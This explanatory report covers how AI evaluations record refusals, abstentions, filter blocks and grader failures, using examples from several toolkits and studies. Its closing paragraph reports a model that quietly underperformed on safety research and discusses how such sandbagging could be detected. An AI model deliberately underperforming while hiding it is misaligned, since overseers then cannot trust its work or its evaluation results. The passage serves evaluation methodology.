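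Epstein's main accuracy score gives no credit for a declined answer. Declined answers also get no credit when people quote only the percentage correct from SimpleQA's three grades. Epstein also reports the rate of confident errors as its main safety measure, because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person, but nothing alerts the clinic to a confident error.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Confident error | Correct, as a share of answers given |
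|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 2.2% | 25.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.7% | 2.9% | 32.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 68.8% |

Kimi K2.6 is 11 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 but makes slightly fewer confident errors, so it could be the better choice for a clinic with staff to handle the declined questions. (Haiku ran through a different service with different settings, which may explain some of its declines. Nobody checked whether each decline was appropriate.)

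Epstein put each question to each model twice, once alone and once with the relevant rule supplied, for a total of 7,952 results. Of these, 38 had no usable score, and Epstein left them out of the averages and listed them by cause:

- 28 came from a question whose supplied rule was out of date
- 6 were replies that the software couldn't read
- 3 were timeouts
- 1 was a request that the provider rejected because of a rate limit

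Epstein also excluded two models entirely. One model's provider had rejected every call. The other model had returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and dropping those would have left a biased subset of questions.

Leaving out the six unreadable replies is debatable, since Epstein describes them as "real model behaviour". Two came from Claude Fable 5 on the questions that determine its main score. Counting those two as wrong lowers the score from 82.2% to 81.0%. Epstein reports both figures, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can use the lower one.

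### When the judge fails

The formats so far mostly describe the model or product under test. When a language model does the grading, the grader can fail too.

The software company DataRobot's toolkit includes a test, *safety_refusal*, that sends harmful prompts to an AI agent. A judge model labels each reply safe (1) or unsafe (0). Sometimes a content filter rejects the judge's request because it contains harmful text. DataRobot marks that case as inconclusive rather than scoring it 0, since the agent did nothing wrong.

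The label is right, but an average that skips these cases could still mislead. A filter is more likely to block a reply full of dangerous detail than a polite refusal, so the inconclusive cases may include more than their share of unsafe replies. Suppose the judge labels 80 replies safe and 5 unsafe, and the filter blocks the other 15. Skipping the 15 gives a safety score of 94%, but the score for all 100 replies could be anywhere from 80%, if all 15 are unsafe, to 95%, if all 15 are safe. An evaluator could narrow that range by sending the 15 to a judge without the filter.

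NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a toolkit for training and testing models, handles failed judge calls in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, the software tags the result "judge_failed", writes it to a separate file and leaves it out of the averages. The evaluator can retry it later. But if the judge responds and the software can't read the response, NeMo Gym counts the model's answer as wrong. UK AISI's Inspect leaves such a result unscored, so the same unreadable verdict lowers a model's score only in NeMo Gym. Inspect's rule seems fairer, because the tested model didn't write the verdict.

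### Benchy and Inspect

In Benchy, the benchmark language, Daniel and colleagues give every result one of three statuses. "Valid" means that the output has the required fields, whether or not they are right. "Invalid output" means that it doesn't, and "execution error" means that the call failed. A record for a failed call looks roughly like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | execution_error |
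| Prediction | null |
| Score | null |
| Contribution | 0.0 |
| Error code | adapter_error |

A failed example has a null score because there was nothing to grade. Its contribution, the value that enters the average, is 0 so that the example stays in the denominator. Most formats don't separate the score from the contribution. Separating them lets someone who prefers another rule recalculate the average from the stored scores.

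Benchy also prints counts with the result. In Daniel and colleagues' example, the score is 0.86 on 100 examples, of which 96 had valid outputs, 2 had invalid outputs and 2 had execution errors. The valid outputs therefore averaged 86 ÷ 96, or about 0.90. The overall score would also have been 0.90, the highest possible, if the four failed examples had received full marks.

Benchy's main gap is that it has no status for a refusal or an abstention. Every field is required and can't be null. A model that reads invoices can write "not legible" in a text field, which makes the output valid but wrong, or leave the field out, which makes the output invalid.

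Inspect has more options. In its current scoring policy, UK AISI describes three things a scorer can do with a result:

| What the scorer does | Typical case | What Inspect stores | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | Right or wrong answer, empty reply, detected refusal | A label, including "no answer" | Counts; "no answer" becomes 0.0 |
| Raises an error | Network failure, bug in the scoring code | The error and no score | Left out, if the run continues |
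| Returns "unscored" | Unreadable verdict from the grader model | NaN and a reason | Left out |

In UK AISI's example, a run has one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grader verdict. The accuracy is 1 out of 2. The log records two scored results and one unscored result, and stores the error separately. If the run also had a refusal, the accuracy would fall to 1 out of 3.

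If an error occurs while the model is working, evaluators can set Inspect to score whatever the model had finished and count the result. This makes sense when an agent crashes its own workspace, because that run would otherwise drop out of the average.

Inspect can also store a reason code that identifies what failed. "Refusal", "no response" and "invalid response format" apply to the tested model, "grader failed" to the grader, and "scoring failed" to the rest of the scoring code. The codes are optional. There is no separate code for a safety filter outside the model, so if a filter blocked a biology question, that would count as the model's own refusal.

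Some of this detail can disappear when an evaluator runs each question several times. Inspect merges the repeated attempts into one result before counting scored questions. By default, one correct attempt and one unscored attempt merge into a 1.0, and the log then shows one scored question and no unscored ones. (Under TTCN-3's rule, the merged result would be inconclusive.) The individual attempts keep their original results, so a reader can still find the unscored attempt, but the summary makes coverage look complete.

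### One blocked question in six formats

The formats differ most in how they would treat a question that a filter blocks without returning any text, as Fable 5's filter did. This table applies each format's rules to that case.

| Format | Likely record | Effect on the main average |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's table | Incorrect or unobserved, depending on what the benchmark's makers released | 0 or left out |
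| EARL | Cannot tell | No average defined |
| AusClinBench | Error row, because the call returned nothing | Left out |
| Benchy | Invalid output or execution error | 0 |
| Inspect | "No answer", or "incorrect" if the scorer only looks for an answer pattern | 0 |
| JMed48k | Incorrect | 0 |

AusClinBench gives a model no points for a question it declines by filling in the form, but leaves the question out of the average if a filter silently blocks it. A product with a strict filter could therefore outscore a model that openly declines. Fable 5 apparently didn't benefit from this, since Epstein lists no silent blocks, but the rule still needs a separate category for silent blocks.

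### A record with four separate fields

The following design is a synthesis that none of these organizations uses in exactly this form. It separates four things that most formats combine into one or two.

| Field | What it contains | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Whether the item applies, decided before the run | W3C's "inapplicable" and ETSI's checklist of capabilities |
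| Status | Answered, declined, no reply or not run | Epstein's "declined", Daniel and colleagues' statuses and W3C's "untested" |
| Cause | What produced the status, and why | UK AISI's reason codes |
| Score | The grader's judgement of an answer, or null | Stanford's empty cells and Daniel and colleagues' null scores |

Take again the question of which human protein SARS-CoV-2 attaches to, where the answer is ACE2. Five of its possible outcomes give these records:

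| Outcome | Applicability | Status | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model replies "ACE2" | Applies | Answered | Model | 1 |
| The model replies that it isn't certain | Applies | Declined | Model, unsure | null |
| A safety filter blocks the question | Applies | Declined | Filter, biology policy | null |
| The provider's server times out | Applies | No reply | Provider, timeout | null |
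| The only grader available runs code | Does not apply | Not run | Test design | null |

If the model had replied "CD4", the record would be the same as the first one except that the score would be 0. In this design, a 0 always means that a grader read an answer and judged it wrong. If the model answers but the grader's verdict is unreadable, the status is "answered", the cause is "grader" and the score is null.

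The record doesn't include a value for the average, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The same five records support several figures:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is an answer right, when there is one? | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| How often does the product answer correctly when the service works? | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| How often does a user get a right answer, outages included? | 1 of 4 | 25% |

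A script that ignored the other fields and turned every null into 0 would report 1 of 5, or 20%. That figure is wrong for any purpose because it penalizes the model for a question that didn't apply.

An evaluator could instead use a single field with a longer list of labels, but such lists tend to force a choice between two true descriptions of the same reply. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) sorts replies into five states. Replies that ended normally are correct, wrong or unreadable, and replies that hit the length limit either have a readable answer or don't. A reply that gives the correct answer, "ACE2", and then hits the limit is grouped with other cut-off replies that have a readable answer, whether right or wrong. The paper avoids losing this information by also recording how the reply ended separately from how the grader scored it. In the four-field record, this reply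 would have the status "answered", the cause "model, length limit" and a score of 1.

### Can readers still rank the models?

Five kinds of outcome don't by themselves give a leaderboard a way to rank models. Xun and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every non-answer as incorrect, even when it was arguably the best reply available. When they removed the images from some questions, GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer in the correct format, with an explanation in Japanese that the figure was missing. The main tables count those replies as wrong. Xun and colleagues study them separately in a test that makes the models guess, and the result doesn't change the headline scores.

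That arrangement resolves much of the objection, because an evaluator who keeps detailed records can still choose one rule and rank by it. If the records contain only ones and zeros, nobody can try a different rule later.

The extra detail also changes rankings less often than one might expect. When Epstein sorted the models by confident errors instead of accuracy, the top six stayed in the same order, apart from a tie, because most models seldom declined to answer. Only Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were clear exceptions. Where those two should rank depends on whether a reader cares more about accuracy or about avoiding confident errors, and anyone who publishes a leaderboard with only one order makes that choice for the reader.

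### Could developers relabel failures as exclusions?

A more serious objection is that extra result categories let developers raise a score after seeing the results. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If its developer then decides that 10 of the 30 wrong answers were due to technical problems and excludes them, the score rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%. If the format allowed only right and wrong, the developer would have had to delete those questions openly.

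One solution is to set the rules before the test. UK AISI's policy is a good starting point because it separates failures in the tested model's output from failures in the grader's. TTCN-3 goes further and doesn't let test writers assign "error" at all. The equivalent for AI would be software that marks a timeout only when it has logged one. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* similarly records how each reply ended before any language model judges the answers, and later judgements can't change that record.

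A rule set in advance can still be bad. One of Epstein's rules excluded any question that no model had answered correctly, on the grounds that it was probably unclear and not just hard. Whether a question counted therefore depended on which models took the test. When Epstein added 15 models, some excluded questions counted again. This change and the repair of two questions moved the earlier models' scores by up to about 1.4 points. The rule currently excludes no questions.

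Another of Epstein's rules was too strict. The software was meant to decide whether the leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, clears a threshold, but it returns no verdict while any result is unmeasured, and 38 are. The model has a score on all 137 questions that matter for this decision, so Epstein applied the rule by hand and found the result undecided. Epstein had also raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, which made it easier to conclude that models fail. The result is undecided at both thresholds, and the change is easy to assess because the paper gives the date, the original figure and the reason.

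Publishing exclusion counts makes relabelling easier to spot if the counts separate the causes. Liu and colleagues publish the number of unscorable web pages for every metric and model, which is more than most benchmarks do. But each number combines pages that had nothing to score with pages that failed to load, so readers can see how many exclusions a model has but not how many the model caused.

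A stronger check is to report the score with every exclusion counted against the model. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges give the same verdict when the wording of their instructions changes. Each call ends in a verdict, a refusal or a malformed output. Suppose a judge gets 100 pairs of instructions, answers both versions in 80 pairs and gives matching verdicts in 72 of those. It refuses one version in 12 pairs and both versions in 8.

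| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 72 of 80 | 90% |
| Treated as a third kind of verdict | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Counted as disagreement | 72 of 100 | 72% |

*JudgeSense* uses the first treatment for its main score and reports the third next to it. It rejects the second because a judge that refused everything would then count as perfectly consistent. It also reports how often judges refuse one or both versions, and compares judges only on items that all of them answered. In this example, a judge that relabelled disagreements as refusals would raise its score under the first treatment but not under the third.

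Such checks limit the gain from relabelling but don't remove the temptation to do it, because many readers will look only at the main score. They also depend on correct labelling.

### Do the extra states reach the reader?

A detailed record helps readers little if only the average is published. Benchy's nulls and Inspect's "no answer" labels both count as zeros in the average, so readers can't tell them from wrong answers.

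If a benchmark's makers publish only summary scores, nobody else can recover the individual results. AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions, but its entry in Stanford's database has only 31 columns. Kirichenko and colleagues provided scores such as precision and recall for the entry, not a label for each response, so users can't look up what a model did on a particular question. The database's entry for IKP, a test of factual recall, is more useful for this because its judge labels responses to 1,400 items as correct, incorrect or refusals.

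When item-level results have to stay private, for example to keep the questions out of training data, printing the counts of each outcome next to the score is an easy substitute. Benchy's 0.86 is much more informative with "96 valid, 2 invalid outputs, 2 execution errors" beside it. Inspect stores the numbers of scored and unscored results with each score, but an evaluator has to count errors and refusals scored as zero from the individual records. The unscored count also omits items for which a scorer returned no result, for instance because they were out of scope. Printing the total number of items as well is the simplest way to let readers check whether the counts add up.

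## How reliably can the different outcomes be told apart?

Reporting the number of refusals and errors next to a score helps readers only if those responses are labeled correctly. To label a response, evaluators usually check the service's status code, extract the answer with a parser, and search for phrases such as "I can't". They may also have a language model judge the text. Mistakes happen at all four steps, and some are large enough to change a study's conclusion.

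### A refusal that looks like a success

When one of Anthropic's filters blocks a question, the service returns a success status and no text, so an evaluation script has to check a separate field, the stop reason, for the word "refusal".

Anthropic's *handling stop reasons*, an older page with examples for the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, told developers that replies with a stop reason contain valid content. A script written on that assumption would pass the empty text to the grader. On the question about SARS-CoV-2, the grader would not find "ACE2" and would mark the answer wrong.

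Reading the stop reason works only if the script recognises every provider's wording. According to *JudgeSense*, Anthropic returns "refusal", services that use OpenAI's format return "content_filter", and Google returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A script that recognises only "refusal" would report a refusal rate of zero for every model from the other providers. An evaluator can test for this before a run by sending each provider a request that its filter reliably blocks and checking the resulting label. Saving the raw stop reason lets others correct the label later.

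PyRIT, Microsoft's safety-testing software, labels blocked replies without using a model to judge them. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* explains that a filtered reply arrives with the error "blocked", and PyRIT records it as a refusal. This check takes little compute and detects blocks reliably. It suits safety tests because filter blocks and model refusals both withhold the harmful content. But both get the same true-or-false score, so anyone who wants to separate them has to keep the error field or the written reason, which mentions the filter.

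### How a cut-off reply became a column of zeros

A parser turns a model's text into data that other software can use. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (Gorelik, 2026) describes a parser failure in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. In one daily scan, the tool scored a couple of dozen items for a user and reported that none was relevant.

The model hit its length limit partway through a reply that should have listed a score for each item. The parser's repair function for damaged replies collected whatever pairs of names and values it could find into a new list, but it took the names from the wrong level of the original structure. The next piece of software looked for the items' identifiers, found none and gave every item the default score of 0. No step produced an error. Two other parts of the system failed in the same way over the next three days.

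The result also looked plausible. If one item in ten is normally relevant, a scan of 24 items will find no relevant ones about 8% of the time, so a user could easily assume from the zeros that nothing relevant had come up that week.

Gorelik proposes testing that the parser returns nothing, or only the complete part, when a reply breaks off. Gorelik also proposes that, before using a default score, the software check that the identifiers in the reply match the items it sent, and print a warning if they don't. The software can also read the stop reason before parsing. Anthropic's API, for example, returns "max_tokens" when a reply hits the token limit. The default score should be an empty value, not 0.

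### Extracting a letter from a multiple-choice answer

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily answers can be extracted from responses to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The study used eight small models and 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU. It compared pattern matching, which searches for strings such as "Answer: C", with xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option.

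| Prompt | No pattern matched | Accuracy with pattern matching | Accuracy with xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Reason step by step | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Reply in a fixed format | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Five worked examples | 0.8% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to be no better than a fixed format when pattern matching extracts the answers, but it scores 2.3 points higher when xFinder does. The pattern matcher found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies, and each of those counted as wrong, which hid the benefit.

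Four people also read a sample of 1,000 replies and recorded the option each model had chosen, or "no valid answer". Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when two raters always agree. On fixed-format replies, agreement with the human readers was 97.9 for pattern matching and 98.4 for the larger version of xFinder. On step-by-step replies, these figures fell to 84.3 and 89.7. The readers still agreed with each other at 97.0 on those replies, so the drop came from the software rather than from unclear replies.

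xFinder's main fault was to report an answer where the readers had found none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. The larger xFinder labelled only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. For 1,000 replies that argued for several options, the figure was 10.9%.

In a further test, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that chose no option. With one of three wordings, the larger version still picked an option for 58.9% of the replies. It was apparently answering the questions itself, because 68.2% of its picks were correct, compared with the 25% expected by chance. About 40% of the replies with that wording would therefore have been scored as correct. The researchers designed the replies to provoke this error, so the rate for ordinary refusals is probably much lower.

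Pattern matching tends to record answers as non-answers, while xFinder tends to make the opposite error, so an evaluator can run both and have a person read the replies on which they differ. Requiring a fixed format removes most of the errors but loses the benefit of reasoning. Letting the model reason first and then asking for only the answer letter in a second message should keep that benefit and still avoid most of the errors.

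All eight models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Molfese and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any. Larger models may follow format instructions more reliably, in which case pattern matching would lose fewer of their answers.

### The apostrophe that hid 20 refusals

Phrase matchers identify refusals by their wording. In their bias audit, Kashif and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. The original filter recognised only straight apostrophes. Llama 3.1 wrote "I can't assist with that request" with a curly apostrophe in 20 replies, so the filter counted those replies as answers.

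The original filter missed 20 refusals because they contained curly apostrophes, and all 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. On the prompts about what action to take, the filter found 38 refusals for North Koreans and 33 for Americans, a ratio of 1.15. After Kashif and colleagues converted the curly apostrophes, it found 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76. The original filter had therefore missed most of the disparity that the audit was meant to measure.

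The filter also mistook some real answers for refusals. It flagged 67 replies to the prompts about feelings, and a hand check found that four were real answers of 495 to 1,353 characters with one of the phrases somewhere in the middle. These four were also about North Koreans, and leaving them in would have raised that ratio from 2.15 to 2.25. All 54 flagged replies that opened with one of the phrases were refusals. A phrase in the first few words is therefore much better evidence of a refusal than the same phrase later on.

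The length rule never flagged a reply that the phrases had missed. On a short-answer test, it would wrongly count answers such as "ACE2", which has only four characters, as refusals.

Checking flagged replies by hand can't reveal refusals that the filter missed. Kashif and colleagues searched the unflagged replies for other refusal wording and found no more refusals, but they did not read a random sample, which would probably have exposed the apostrophe problem. The original filter had left 289 of the 360 replies unflagged, including the 20 refusals, so a random sample of 50 from those 289 would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one refusal.

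### How well do model graders recognise an abstention?

Abstentions are harder than refusals to detect by matching phrases, because a model can avoid answering without saying so. For example, "Records from that period are incomplete" doesn't answer a question about who designed a bridge, but it contains no standard phrase for declining to answer. Moon used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to sort replies to short factual questions into correct, wrong and not attempted. Moon checked these labels with a second model grader and a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence of each reply.

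The two model graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention in 97.5% of about 3,300 cases. The phrase rule agreed with the main grader in 93.8%. Since two models can make the same mistake, Moon also labelled 300 replies without seeing which model wrote them or how the graders scored them. A Claude model labelled the same replies independently, and Moon settled the eight disagreements.

| Grader | Agreement with Moon's final labels, 240 random replies | Agreement on 60 replies that the main grader and the phrase rule scored differently |
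|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (main grader) | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (second grader) | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Phrase rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The phrase rule missed more than a third of the abstentions across Moon's 12 main model versions. In 12.7% of replies, the model abstained with a listed phrase in the first sentence, and in another 7.7% it abstained without one. The rule's agreement on abstentions was still 93.8% because most replies are ordinary answers, which it seldom mistakes for abstentions. The share of abstentions it missed also varied widely between models. For one version of SmolLM3, the main grader counted 12% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 0.2%. Comparing how cautious models are could therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of grader.

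The final version of OLMo 3 7B scored −0.234 using the main grader's abstentions and −0.543 using the phrase rule's, with both scores deducting 3 points for a wrong answer. The coding of abstentions accounts for 0.273 of the 0.309 gap. The main cause is 143 replies, out of 1,000, that the grader counted as abstentions and the rule counted as answers. The second score replaces each of these replies with the model's best guess, which was right only 18% of the time, so most of them incur the 3-point deduction.

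Telling the model which words to use nearly removes the problem of identifying abstentions. When the prompt limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the phrase rule and the main grader disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. But that instruction also made the models abstain far more often. For measuring how a model behaves without the instruction, a model grader with a hand-checked sample is the better choice.

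Moon's figures support that choice only for similar material. The random sample came from a single prompt format, and all the questions had short answers. A later check used 100 replies from the training experiments, half of them chosen because they were hard to classify. Agreement with the final labels fell to 89% for the main grader and 52% for the phrase rule.

A judge's label also depends on what text the evaluator gives it. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks how renewable energy works and the model replies with a guacamole recipe. PyRIT's judge labels this a refusal if it is given the original request, but not if it is given only the recipe. Treating an off-topic reply as a refusal is questionable, because a weak model may have misunderstood the request, and a safety test would then credit it with caution. Keeping "off topic" as a separate label would prevent that.

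Asking one judge for several things at once causes errors too. Microsoft reports that judges rating how harmful replies are often give high scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb", apparently because the text mentions building a bomb. PyRIT therefore uses separate model calls to detect refusals and rate severity.

### When the judge declines to judge

*JudgeSense* tested 25 models as judges on tasks that included choosing which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19. On identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined. An evaluator who used Sonnet to score a medical benchmark would therefore lose many results for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

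Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the software couldn't read. If the software had counted the refusals as unreadable, it would have reported a formatting failure in 41.7% of calls. The correct rate, which excludes refused calls, is 22.4%. That is still high, and it depended on the wording of the instruction. The rate was 32.7% under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other.

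Even this division can misclassify replies. *JudgeSense* counts a refusal only when the provider flags it, so if a judge wrote "I can't assess medical claims" in ordinary text, the reply would count as unreadable. Some judges returned "UNCLEAR" on other tasks, which also counted as unreadable, although it is arguably an abstention. A high rate of unreadable replies may therefore not be a formatting problem, which a reader can check by looking at some of the replies.

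The refusals also make it harder to measure how consistent Sonnet's verdicts are when the instruction's wording changes. Missing verdicts prevent 130 pairs of replies from being compared, so Sonnet's consistency on this task could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. Restricting the comparison to the 187 of 250 items that Sonnet, Opus and Haiku all answered changed their estimated sensitivity to wording by less than 0.01. That is reassuring about those 187 items, but how Sonnet would have judged the items it declined remains unknown.

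Evaluators can catch this problem by counting refusals separately for each judge and each subject. They can then send the declined items to another judge, as long as both judges score a shared set of items so that a difference in strictness between the judges isn't mistaken for a difference in quality.

### Replies that no single label fits

Some replies are part answer and part refusal. In the bias audit's prompts about feelings, 36 replies began with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. Counting these as refusals would raise the three models' combined total from 43 to 51 for North Koreans and from 20 to 48 for Americans. The ratio between the two groups would fall from 2.15 to 1.06, almost eliminating the disparity.

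Counting replies with disclaimers as plain answers preserves the ratio but hides another difference. Gemma and Mistral never refused, but they added a disclaimer to 10 of 120 replies about Americans and 1 of 120 about North Koreans. Both results support the separate category that Kashif and colleagues propose.

A disclaimer before a complete answer is a minor inconvenience, but a partial refusal may leave out the part the user needed. If a model declines one part of a four-part question, the evaluator can label each part and record three answers and one refusal. This requires a marking scheme that divides the question in advance, as many schemes for long answers already do. For a simple factual question, one label is usually enough.

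A model whose reasoning is cut off may have been working towards an answer. Moon tested OLMo 3 Think, which reasons at length before replying, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At the 75% threshold, 17% of its replies reached the limit before the reasoning ended. Moon coded these as abstentions, and they made up about half of the model's 35% abstention rate. The model scored −0.43, but would have scored −0.94 if unfinished replies had counted as wrong. Neither treatment is accurate, because the model neither declined nor gave a wrong answer.

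Scores can mislead when a grader counts truncated replies as abstentions. An early training version of SmolLM3 hit its 256-token limit on 99% of replies, and the main grader classed most of them as abstentions. That version scored +0.158, while all 12 of Moon's main versions scored below zero. The next training version finished most of its replies and scored −1.083. Judged by score alone, this change would look like a serious loss of judgement. Moon recognises that truncation caused the positive score and doesn't treat it as evidence of caution.

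In both cases, before any grader reads a reply, the evaluator can record whether it reached its limit, then rerun the unfinished items with a higher limit. If rerunning them is too expensive, the evaluator can report two scores, one counting unfinished replies as abstentions and the other counting them as wrong. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B, where 11.2% of replies were cut off, Moon's two scores are −0.14 and −0.48.

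A grader that reads one result at a time would record an unannounced refusal as inability. OpenAI reported in November 2026, for example, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. To detect an unannounced refusal, an evaluator needs tasks of equal difficulty that differ only in their stated purpose, and enough of them to distinguish a consistent gap in performance from chance. Even a clear gap would not establish the cause, because the stated purpose might confuse the model rather than make it unwilling.
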